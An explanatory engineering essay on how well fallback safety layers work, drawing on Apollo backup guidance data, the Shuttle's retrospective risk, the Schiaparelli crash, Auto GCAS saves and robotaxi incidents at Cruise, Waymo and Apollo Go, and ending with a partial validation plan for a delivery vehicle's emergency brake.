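Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, Apollo 10 took one to lunar orbit, and Apollo 11 landed. On the first and last of these flights, the crew calibrated the gyros in space, so the results can be compared with the last calibration on the ground. The biases had changed by these amounts, in degrees per hour:

| Gyro axis | Three-sigma allowance | Apollo 9 | Apollo 11 |
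|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Y | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Z | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All six changes were well within the allowance. Their root mean square was 0.14° per hour, compared with a predicted standard deviation of about 0.23° per hour, so the forecast of typical drift seems sound and perhaps slightly cautious. The two Apollo 11 calibrations were 22 days apart, four more than the model allowed for, which made the comparison a little harder to pass. The launch-pad calibration had an uncertainty of 0.37° per hour, so some of the measured change may not have been real drift.

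The flights provide much less evidence about rare, large changes, which are the most likely to make an abort fail. If the six changes were independent, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the chance that a change exceeds its allowance. The model's estimate is about 0.3%, which six measurements are too few to confirm.

The crew could correct the drift by calibrating in space, so the forecast for an uncorrected launch-pad bias mattered only if they skipped that step. On Apollo 10, the scheduled calibration did not happen. The backup still performed well, but the flight shows why the engineers needed a separate error model for an uncorrected bias.

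The backup also steered some real manoeuvres. On Apollo 9, it controlled a burn of the descent engine. The burn missed its target by 0.3 metres per second according to the backup's own measurement, and by 0.42 according to the primary system's. On Apollo 10, it controlled a burn of the ascent engine that changed the vehicle's speed by 1,164 metres per second, and its pointing error never exceeded 0.1°. The backup controlled no burns on Apollo 11.

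These were planned exercises with a working primary system. None of the three crews had to abort, so there were no real demands on the backup. The flights showed that the backup could measure and steer accurately, but they could not show how often it would save a crew after an unexpected failure.

### Anomalies outside the error tables

The problems that did occur had little to do with gyro drift:

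| Flight | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 9 | A warning light came on when the crew started the backup, and stayed on | Probably faulty instrumentation |
| Apollo 9 | The keyboard's error light often came on after the crew pressed "clear" | An unreliable switch |
| Apollo 10 | The backup and the primary system disagreed by 20° about an angle | They defined the angle differently |
| Apollo 10 | The lander swung rapidly when its two stages separated | The selected steering mode |
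| Apollo 11 | The backup had a sideways velocity error of 2.7 metres per second on reaching orbit | Wrong heading data |
| Apollo 11 | One segment of the display stayed dark | A failed part or a broken wire |

The error tables include none of these causes. The swing on Apollo 10 could have been the most dangerous in an abort. Someone had selected a mode that pointed the lander's Z axis at the command module, which helps the radar to find it. When the backup began automatic control near staging, it followed its settings and turned the lander towards the command module with no limit on the turn rate. In an abort from the descent, the same mistake could have pointed the engine the wrong way just as the crew needed to climb.

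The software had some protection against this, because the backup would not start an engine automatically unless the crew had selected guidance steering. But the crew also used a manual command, which NASA had introduced because the backup computer could shut off the engine when restarting after a power disturbance. This command overrode the automatic one, so a manual start in the wrong steering mode might have bypassed the protection. Kurten doesn't analyse this combination, and nothing like it happened on these flights.

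The heading error on Apollo 11 was 0.087°. At a typical lunar orbital speed of about 1,700 metres per second, this error produces a sideways velocity of about 2.6 metres per second, close to the 2.7 recorded. The alignment allowance for an abort from the surface was 0.126°, so a simulation could easily have included an error of 0.087°. Correcting it would have used less than 3% of the 106 metres per second available for the rendezvous.

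The cause of the error matters more than its size. The error tables treat misalignment as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.042°, which makes an error of 0.87° practically impossible, but errors caused by wrong data don't follow that distribution and can be much larger. A heading error ten times as large would have produced a sideways velocity of about 26 metres per second, and correcting it would have used a quarter of the rendezvous budget.

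The false warning on Apollo 9 could have caused an unnecessary abort. NASA's rules called for an abort if either guidance system failed during a landing mission, because the crew could not safely continue with only one. Apollo 9 continued because the computer passed its self-test, the sensor temperature was correct and the gyros calibrated well. A crew close to the lunar surface would have had much less time for these checks. A warning light that stays on also can't alert the crew to a real fault later.

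The keyboard and display faults would have mattered most if the primary system had failed. The crew would then have had to type radar measurements into the backup, at least six before most rendezvous burns and nine before the first. The unreliable "clear" button would have slowed data entry. The dark segment on Apollo 11 made a 3 in one position look the same as a 9, so the crew could have misread a value when checking it. The 20° disagreement on Apollo 10 was harmless once the crew understood it, but during a descent it could have made them suspect a healthy system.

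The button fault had already appeared once in ground testing, but engineers attributed it to someone not pressing the button all the way down and closed the case. After Apollo 9, they rewired the switches, which made the keyboard sensitive to electrical noise that could imitate a button press. An estimate that assumes a perfect keyboard would account for neither the original fault nor the side effect of the repair.

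### What the backup shared with the primary system

NASA required the backup to work independently during critical phases, but before then it depended on the primary system. About ten minutes before the powered descent, the crew copied the primary's position and velocity estimates into the backup, and five minutes later they aligned its orientation with the primary's. An undetected error in the primary at that point would have passed to the backup. The crew could also enter position and velocity by hand if the primary was not working.

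In 11 alignments over the three flights, the primary and backup systems agreed to within 0.04° on every axis, inside the limit of 0.067°. That is good evidence that the backup copied the primary's orientation accurately, but the two would have agreed just as closely if the primary had been wrong. The in-flight gyro calibration also used the primary as its reference.

Ground testing revealed less obvious connections between the backup and primary systems. The backup computer originally got its timing signal from the vehicle's instrumentation, which also received a signal from the primary system's clock. Switching on the primary sent electrical noise through the instrumentation and disturbed the backup's memory, so engineers gave the backup its own clock. To protect the backup from power disturbances, they later connected it to a second electrical supply, which also powered the primary. A short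 circuit in the backup could then have disabled both systems, so NASA kept this connection off unless the primary had already failed.

### One hundred simulated Apollo 12 descents

The probability of needing an abort is a separate question from whether the backup will work. The simulations of Apollo 12's ascent had a counterpart for the descent, in which Carman and Montez (1969), in *Apollo 12 (Mission H-1) Spacecraft Dispersion Analysis*, ran 100 landings under the primary guidance system. In each run, the computer drew random errors for the sensors, landing radar, engine, starting position and slope of the ground. A run counted as a violation if any of these things happened:

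- The lander ran out of propellant before touchdown.
- The radar failed to start correcting the altitude before the final approach.
- The lander reached the ground before its planned vertical descent.
- It was above 600 feet and descending too fast for its altitude to leave a safe margin for an abort.

None of the 100 descents violated these criteria, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation is about 3%, the same as for the 100 simulated ascents. This bound applies to how often an abort would be needed, not to how well the backup would perform, because the backup never took control in these simulations.

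The bound also covers only the modelled errors. Carman and Montez simulated fully automatic landings, although a pilot would normally choose the final landing spot and could use more propellant. They left out an engine valve malfunction that would have cut 60 seconds from the time available to correct the approach. Their figures for remaining propellant did not allow for malfunctions. If one descent in 20 had involved a serious fault of this kind, the real violation rate could have exceeded 3% even though all 100 simulations succeeded.

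The study's forecast also depended heavily on one entry in the error model, the accelerometer bias. Carman and Montez first assumed a three-sigma bias of 0.6 centimetres per second squared and predicted that 99% of landings would fall inside an ellipse extending 3.2 nautical miles from its centre along the flight path. When new information reduced the assumed bias to 0.2 centimetres per second squared, this distance fell to 1.2 nautical miles.

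### The Space Shuttle's early risk, re-estimated

Forecasts can be checked more directly when a vehicle flies many times and engineers later discover what they missed. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at earlier points in the programme. The risk model combined fault trees, which show how component failures can together cause a system failure, with event trees, which trace what may follow from an initial event. Hamlin and colleagues revised the model as they learned more.

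The recalculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares Hamlin's results with earlier forecasts. One forecast put the risk at 1 in 35, and another put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the recalculated figure is right, the higher forecast was too low by a factor of almost three, and the lower by a factor of 80 to 800.

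The Shuttle flew 24 successful missions before NASA lost Challenger on the 25th. Those successes give an upper bound of about 12% on the loss rate, so they could not rule out either 1 in 12 or 1 in 10,000. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight, the Shuttle had about a 12% chance of completing the first 24. The programme may therefore have been lucky, or the retrospective estimate may be somewhat too high.

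Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much risk a good analysis would have missed at the time. They took Hamlin's figures and set the probabilities of solid rocket motor failure and ascent debris strikes, which caused the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to modern values, as if those accidents had not occurred. The full risk was about five times the adjusted risk before the 25th flight and about three times the adjusted risk before the 87th.

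A factor of five means about 80% of the risk came from causes the analysts would have missed or underestimated. In the earlier formula for a fallback's failure rate, the unmodelled term would be four times as large as the modelled one. But the Shuttle's factor of five is uncertain, because it depends on a reconstruction by people who knew which accidents had happened, and it can't include dangers that never caused an accident and remain unknown.

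The factor also varied between rockets. Benjamin and colleagues found that the ratio of early failure rates to their estimates of the known risks was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, 3 for the American Atlas and 1 for Delta. Delta was based on an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches. Those failures had already revealed most of the surprises, and Delta's designers had replaced Thor's unreliable parts. But reusing an old design does not guarantee that there will be few surprises, as the Ariane 501 accident showed.

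Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than falling steadily with each flight. It barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Over the whole programme, the risk fell almost tenfold.

The Shuttle's risk also rose at times. NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, and the new process unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this increased total risk by about 80%. An estimate made before the change would have been out of date, even though the Shuttle's engines, computers and crew procedures were the same.

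### Schiaparelli's second of violent rotation

The Shuttle analysis estimates how much risk the forecasts missed. The loss of Schiaparelli, an uncrewed European test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016, shows how one omission can lead to a crash. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) traces the crash to conflicting information in the onboard computer, which caused the landing sequence to end too early.

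Schiaparelli's parachute opened about three minutes after the lander entered the Martian atmosphere. Refractor's *ESA confirms cause of Schiaparelli spacecraft's Mars crash* reports that the lander then swung so violently that, for about a second, it rotated faster than its inertial measurement unit was designed to handle. The unit, which measured rotation much as the lunar module's gyros did, saturated, meaning that its output reached its maximum.

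Planète Mars' *Le rapport d'enquête sur le crash de Schiaparelli* describes what followed:

1. The unit indicated saturation for longer than the fast rotation really lasted.
2. The computer assumed that the lander had kept turning at the maximum rate, and calculated that it had turned 165° and was almost upside down.
3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the computer combined this distance with the wrong orientation and placed the ground above the lander.
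4. With a negative altitude, the computer started the final landing steps. It released the parachute and fired the engines for only three seconds.
5. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

The third step follows from geometry. For a radar beam that points straight down when the lander is upright, the altitude is roughly the measured distance times the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a correct distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. According to BBC News' *Schiaparelli*, the engines should have fired for about 30 seconds.

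IFLScience's *Mars lander crashed because it thought it was underground* reports that the causes identified by the inquiry included uncertainty in the model of the parachute's motion and a design that was not robust enough to cope with the sensor error. David, in *Europe's Crash-Landing on Mars*, adds a problem with the management of subcontractors and the acceptance of hardware. More simulated landings with the same parachute model would probably not have revealed the failure if that model rarely or never made the lander rotate fast enough to saturate the sensor.

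ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that, after the crash, the control system behaved the same way in simulation when it received the erroneous information. This suggests that fault injection could have exposed the weakness before launch. Engineers could have saturated the rotation sensor for different lengths of time and watched how the computer responded, without having to predict the parachute's exact motion.

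A simple check could also have rejected a negative altitude during the descent, because the lander could not be underground. Unlike the dirty lidar window on the delivery vehicle, this fault produced an impossible value. But a lander can't stop in the air until its computer finds the error, so the check would have needed a second estimate of altitude or orientation that did not depend on the saturated measurement.

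## Fallbacks in service: fighter aircraft and robotaxis

Schiaparelli attempted only one landing, which failed. A fallback layer in regular service can be called on for years, across hundreds of machines. Records of this kind of service now exist for fighter aircraft that pull up automatically before they hit the ground, and for robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver.

### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS rolls a fighter upright and pulls it up when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says it relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. The software compares the aircraft's projected path with the land around it and acts at the last instant. According to Asia Times, the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

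The late intervention fits the developers' decision to prioritise not interfering over preventing collisions. A pilot who is flying low on purpose may plan to pull up with very little time to spare, and an earlier automatic pull-up would take over unnecessarily. But intervening late leaves little margin for error. A fighter losing height at 200 metres per second drops 20 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a small error in the map, the GPS position or the predicted climb could matter.

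Before Auto GCAS entered service, a researcher named Mapes estimated in a study that every dollar spent on it would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft, according to Air Combat Command, which organises and equips the US Air Force's combat units. In tests that ended in autumn 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate under the test conditions would be 0.18%.

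By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), and the Air Force had confirmed four saves. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of the pilots was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high acceleration. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

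Eleven saves are too few to confirm that estimate. Even if the system had never failed in service, 11 successes would only put an upper bound of 24% on its failure rate, and it would take 149 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 98%. The published total also comes without a count of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. If there had been three such crashes, for example, the success rate would be 11 in 14, or 79%.

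Auto GCAS can't prevent most aircraft losses, because most have other causes. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Preventing 98% of these crashes would avoid about three-quarters of the deaths but only a quarter of the losses. Asia Times reported that F-16s with older, analogue flight controls still lacked the system after newer ones had it. The system is also inactive during landing and aerial refuelling.

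### From a human pilot to a learned controller

An important part of the safety argument for Auto GCAS carries over to a learned controller, because the software's response doesn't depend on why the aircraft is heading for the ground. It can respond the same way to an unconscious pilot and a badly trained neural network.

The record of saves is harder to apply to learned controllers. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, and when they do, the cause is often physiological and doesn't affect the GPS receiver or the map. A learned controller might use the same GPS receiver as its fallback layer, so a wrong position could both steer the aircraft towards a hill and prevent the monitor from detecting it.

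After the pull-up, a pilot who has just come close to crashing will normally climb away, but a network that regains control in similar conditions may repeat the same command. A single fault could therefore cause a long series of demands on the fallback. Pilots also complain about unneeded takeovers, but if a network were flying, engineers would have to look for them in the flight data.

### The minimal risk condition

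A robotaxi has no pilot to take back control, so its fallback has to end in a state the car can hold by itself. This state is called the minimal risk condition, and in practice the car either stops where it is or pulls over first. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is an overstatement, because the term refers to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest risk available.

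Each way of reaching this state depends on assumptions. Stopping in the lane is safe only if following drivers can avoid the car and nobody urgently needs the road, and pulling over is safe only if the car can move without hurting anyone.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her 20 feet. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Koopman combined Exponent's report with a law firm's investigation to reconstruct the sequence:

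| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Response of the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The pedestrian is about to cross the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will cross and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on converging paths | Predicts both paths but doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed and loses track of her about a second later |
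| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Increases speed slightly |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi reaches 19.1 mph | Sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | Starts to pull over a twentieth of a second later |
| 5.8 | A front wheel has been slipping against her legs | Enters a degraded mode and slows down |
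| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to its final stop | |

According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. It was then travelling at 18.4 mph, and to stop within 21.5 feet it would have needed to decelerate at about 5.2 metres per second squared, plus some more to make up for the delay before the brakes acted. That is close to the deceleration assumed for the delivery vehicle in the earlier examples. The software eventually commanded an emergency stop because it detected an object in the car's path, even though it had lost track of the pedestrian.

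Part of the software meant to reduce risk after a collision caused the second movement. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that this software selected between pulling over and staying still, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It had classified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it selected pulling over. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

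The manoeuvre was safe only if the car's path was clear, but the pedestrian was under the car, largely hidden from the lidar by the car's body. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The filter that treated scenes alike wherever the block stood also had images of the hazard and didn't use them.

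The car could have dragged the pedestrian much farther, since the software could have moved it up to 100 feet, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, and the software registered the difference in wheel speeds as a failed speed sensor. The check for sensor faults limited the harm from a different fault only because her body happened to make the wheel slip.

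Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a test that disabled components one at a time might never have revealed the problem. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to collisions that other drivers cause, even if it can't predict how they will unfold. His argument is persuasive here because the safest response was simply to keep the car still, which didn't require the software to work out where the pedestrian was.

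Remote staff had a video and audio connection within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started pulling over without waiting for their approval. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. A rule that kept every car still after a collision would have prevented the dragging but left more cars blocking the road.

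The response to a later crash was more cautious. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026 and stopped almost immediately in its lane. A remote worker called emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This case was much easier because the student had walked to the pavement and had minor injuries.

### Cruise's estimate of how often it could happen again

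Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and simulating comparable situations. It then estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled systems were in a car that drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

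According to Luu's notes, Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles before this crash. If such collisions happened once every 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles would be about 39%. If they happened once every 100 million miles, the chance would be about 5%. The crash therefore fits the shorter interval better, although a single event can't establish the rate.

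According to the recall report, the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", but in Koopman's reconstruction, remote staff saw the pedestrian on the bonnet before the car ran over her. If Cruise's simulations always started with a person on the ground, they may have missed other ways for someone to end up under the car. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but this does not show that the software would recognise every trapped person.

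### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

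Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 800 robotaxis share 20 remote workers, and each request takes half a minute to answer, so the team can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal evening, each car makes one request every 80 minutes. The whole fleet then makes only 10 requests a minute, and most cars don't have to wait for a free worker.

During a power cut, each car might make a request after every five minutes of driving. The team can still release only 40 cars a minute, so only 40 × 5 = 200 cars would be moving at any time. The other 600 would be waiting, for an average of 15 minutes each. Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars waiting, and reducing the average wait to about half a minute would take roughly four times as many workers as on a normal evening.

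The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows how a fleet can block the streets even when every car follows a sensible rule. One uncertain car is being cautious when it waits for a second opinion, but when hundreds wait for the same team, each additional request makes all the others wait longer. The stopped cars also create unusual traffic, which may prompt more requests.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started to have problems. That would have helped only if the cars could reach a safe place without further confirmation. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release them in a particular order. A system that treats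 each car's request separately cannot work out that order.

The power cut may also have affected the connection between the cars and the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disabled mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog. If a weak connection also contributed, the power cut both increased the need for remote help and made it harder to reach, which is a common-cause failure. An earthquake could do the same on a larger scale, at a time when emergency vehicles need the roads.

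### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, the common cause may have been in the robotaxi service itself. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). According to EVMagz, some stopped on elevated highways, temporarily stranding their passengers. Police reported no injuries.

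Passengers could not rely on remote help either. The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) describes social media videos of people in stalled cars trying to contact customer service, including one whose calls went unanswered. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that, about half an hour into the stoppage, one passenger's car played an automated message attributing it to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was likely. The police called it a system failure, and neither explanation covers which component failed or why the cars couldn't pull over.

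Failure rates for individual cars can hide this risk. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each stops unexpectedly once in every 1,000 hours. If they stop independently, about one car stops each hour, and local staff can collect it. If all the stops have a common cause, the same rate per car could mean no stops for six weeks and then all 1,000 cars stopping at once.

A safety proof for each car has the same limitation. A car's recoverable set covers its own position, speed and surroundings, but not whether the next street is already full of stopped robotaxis. All 100 cars in Wuhan could have met their individual stopping requirements and still blocked an ambulance. Engineers therefore have to assess each car, and also the fleet, its network and its remote staff as one system.

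### A wrong answer from remote staff

A quick answer from remote staff can also be dangerous if it is wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The sequence was:

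1. The robotaxi stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Its software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The robotaxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

The robotaxi had already taken the safe action by stopping, but the remote worker's answer led it to move off and pass the bus illegally. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the robotaxi moved off. There was no crash. When the NTSB published these preliminary findings in March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

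A Simplex fallback takes authority away from the learned controller. Remote assistance in Austin did the opposite, because an answer from remote staff released the car from a stop that its own software had chosen. A mistake by remote staff can therefore introduce a new danger.

Suppose a robotaxi asks remote staff for help at one in ten stopped school buses, and they wrongly tell it to go in one in 50 of those cases. Their answers then cause two illegal passes for every 1,000 buses. If the car instead waited until the bus moved away, it would avoid these passes but cause some delay. The error rate could be higher than staff training suggests if the scenes that confuse the software, such as a bus in glare, are also hard for a person to judge.

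This is the only school-bus case in which the NTSB's preliminary account identifies a wrong answer from remote staff. Waymo attributed the pattern that led to its recall to a different cause.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the defect to an interaction between two functions. One moves a robotaxi out of the way when it might be impeding a priority vehicle, such as a bus, and the other predicts what other road users will do. The first function had caused no known problem of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars made these predictions. After that, a robotaxi waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

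The rule to avoid impeding buses stayed the same after the release, but the predictions that triggered it changed. Testing only the accuracy of the new predictions might not reveal the problem, because it appears when another function acts on them.

Waymo identified the behaviour in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its filing lists 12 traffic citations linked to the defect, from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes an Austin school district spokesman who said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the correction. The two figures cover different periods, and Waymo's includes only citations it linked to the defect.

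Violations continued in 2026. The January case came nearly two months after the last vehicle received the correction. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026) dates the opening to 6 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

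Both statements can be true. The November correction may have removed one cause and left others, including wrong answers from remote staff, and later changes may have fixed some of those. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because schools close for much of the summer and violations lead to citations only if someone records them. The inquiry's opening means NHTSA has serious doubts about the recall, but it doesn't establish that the correction failed.

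### Missing denominators

To calculate a failure rate, engineers need to know how many demands a fallback layer faced as well as how many it failed. Twenty illegal passes would be a 10% failure rate if robotaxis had met 200 stopped school buses and 0.1% if they had met 20,000. A growing fleet can also have more violations each month while its failure rate falls. The count of 7,000 dark signals in San Francisco includes only successful crossings, so it leaves out the number of failures.

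Successful interventions are also harder to identify for robotaxis than for Auto GCAS. When Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up seconds before it would have hit a mountain, there is clear evidence of a save. When a robotaxi's fallback brakes and no collision follows, someone has to judge whether it prevented a collision, took over unnecessarily or responded to a danger that would have passed anyway. Companies can estimate this by simulating what would have happened without the intervention, but the estimate depends on the simulator.

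Some failures are also much easier to detect than others. The Austin bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. A city without such cameras could have as many violations but far fewer citations. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened NHTSA's first school-bus investigation after a single media report from Atlanta. Its summary listed no reports from the manufacturer.

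Even after a serious crash, a written report can omit the fallback's part in it. Cruise uploaded the full video of the October 2023 crash to NHTSA the next day, but its written reports left out the pull-over and the dragging at one day and ten days, and mentioned them only at 30 days. Anyone who relied on the first two reports would have recorded a collision caused by a human driver, followed by a successful emergency stop.

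## How to validate a fallback layer

A validation plan defines what counts as a demand and as a failure before testing starts, to avoid miscounts like the one that Cruise's early reports made likely. The eight steps below work through such a plan for the delivery vehicle and its emergency brake, using invented test results.

### 1. State the claim per demand

Suppose the learned policy needs the fallback brake once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and the operator will accept one collision in 100,000 hours. The brake then has to work at least 99% of the times it is needed. The validation plan has to count stops on a level crossing as failures, along with missed interventions. It also needs a separate limit on unneeded takeovers, because a vehicle that braked constantly would meet the collision target but be unusable.

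Testers can create situations that need the brake, so they don't have to wait 1,000 hours for each one. But the collision rate also depends on how often the policy needs the brake. If a retrained policy needs it every 100 hours, the vehicle will have ten times as many collisions, even though the brake still meets its claim. The plan therefore needs a limit on how often the policy needs the brake too.

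### 2. Pair every assumption with a test

NASA's formal model of Simplex is a good starting point for the list of assumptions. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, describe the whole system in a language that combines software steps with continuous motion, and use a theorem prover to check the safety argument. The learned controller can remain a black box. For the delivery vehicle, engineers would have to prove three things:

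1. At the start, the vehicle is clear of obstacles, and either the monitor's condition holds or the brake can still stop the vehicle in time.
2. Whatever the policy does between two checks, the vehicle stays clear of obstacles. If the monitor's condition no longer holds at the next check, the brake can still stop the vehicle in time.
3. From any state where the brake can stop the vehicle in time, the vehicle stays safe for as long as the brake is in control.

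The proof can reveal requirements that the designers missed. In an example with one drone following another, the proof worked only if the time between checks was at most the drones' speed range divided by the braking deceleration. For a range of 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is two seconds.

Engineers should still check a formal result with ordinary arithmetic. With those numbers and one second between checks, the switch rule printed in the paper lets the follower stay under learned control 7.5 metres behind a hovering leader. But the follower could travel 20 metres before stopping, 10 before the next check and 10 while braking. The printed rule also permits a smaller gap when checks are less frequent, so it probably contains a misprint that may not be in the verified code.

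Slagel and colleagues leave aside the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. Engineers therefore have to add the physical assumptions themselves, each with a test that could refute it:

| Assumption | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² on every permitted road | Stop from 10 m/s on wet leaves, fully loaded, with worn brake pads |
| Braking force arrives within 0.02 seconds | Time it with cold brakes and a weak battery |
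| The lidar detects everything the vehicle could hit | Approach low, dark and narrow objects with a dirty window |
| The monitor decides every 0.1 seconds | Overload the computer and record the longest gap |
| Every command passes through the switch | Try to drive the vehicle from workshop mode and the diagnostic port |

The 0.02-second limit comes from the 20 centimetres allotted to brake delay in the error budget. A real brake might well fail this test. If the force took 0.15 seconds to arrive, the vehicle would travel 1.5 metres before braking began, three times its half-metre margin.

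### 3. Check the model against new hardware data

Suppose engineers fit their stopping model to 200 stops that two vehicles made in spring. They should then write down its predictions for a third vehicle before testing that vehicle in autumn. Suppose the third vehicle makes 60 stops, and 45 are longer than the predicted median. If the model were right, a result this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 such tests. The model is therefore biased, even if all 60 stops were shorter than the permitted 10 metres.

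If three stops on wet leaves exceed 10 metres, the team can lower the assumed deceleration or keep the vehicle off leafy streets. Either change is based on the 60 stops, so the team needs new stops to check the revised model.

### 4. Collect handover states from the actual policy

Engineers next drive the vehicle on the streets it will serve, running the current policy with a safety driver on board. At each handover, they record the vehicle's state, the weather, the road surface and the condition of the sensors.

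Real handovers are scarce. At one handover per 1,000 driving hours, ten vehicles each driving ten hours a day would produce about 36 a year. The team can supplement these with states in which the monitor came close to intervening, and with simulated handovers that match the real ones.

Live tests should cover handover states in proportion to how often they occur. If 10% of handovers happen on bends, about 30 of 299 test takeovers should too. If all 30 succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on bends is below about 9.5%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% on bends alone, at the same confidence, would take another 269 takeovers there without a failure.

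### 5. Inject faults throughout the fallback layer

Fault injection should cover the fallback layer itself as well as the learned policy:

| Place | Injected fault | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Repeat an old lidar image while the vehicle moves | The monitor detects the frozen image and brakes |
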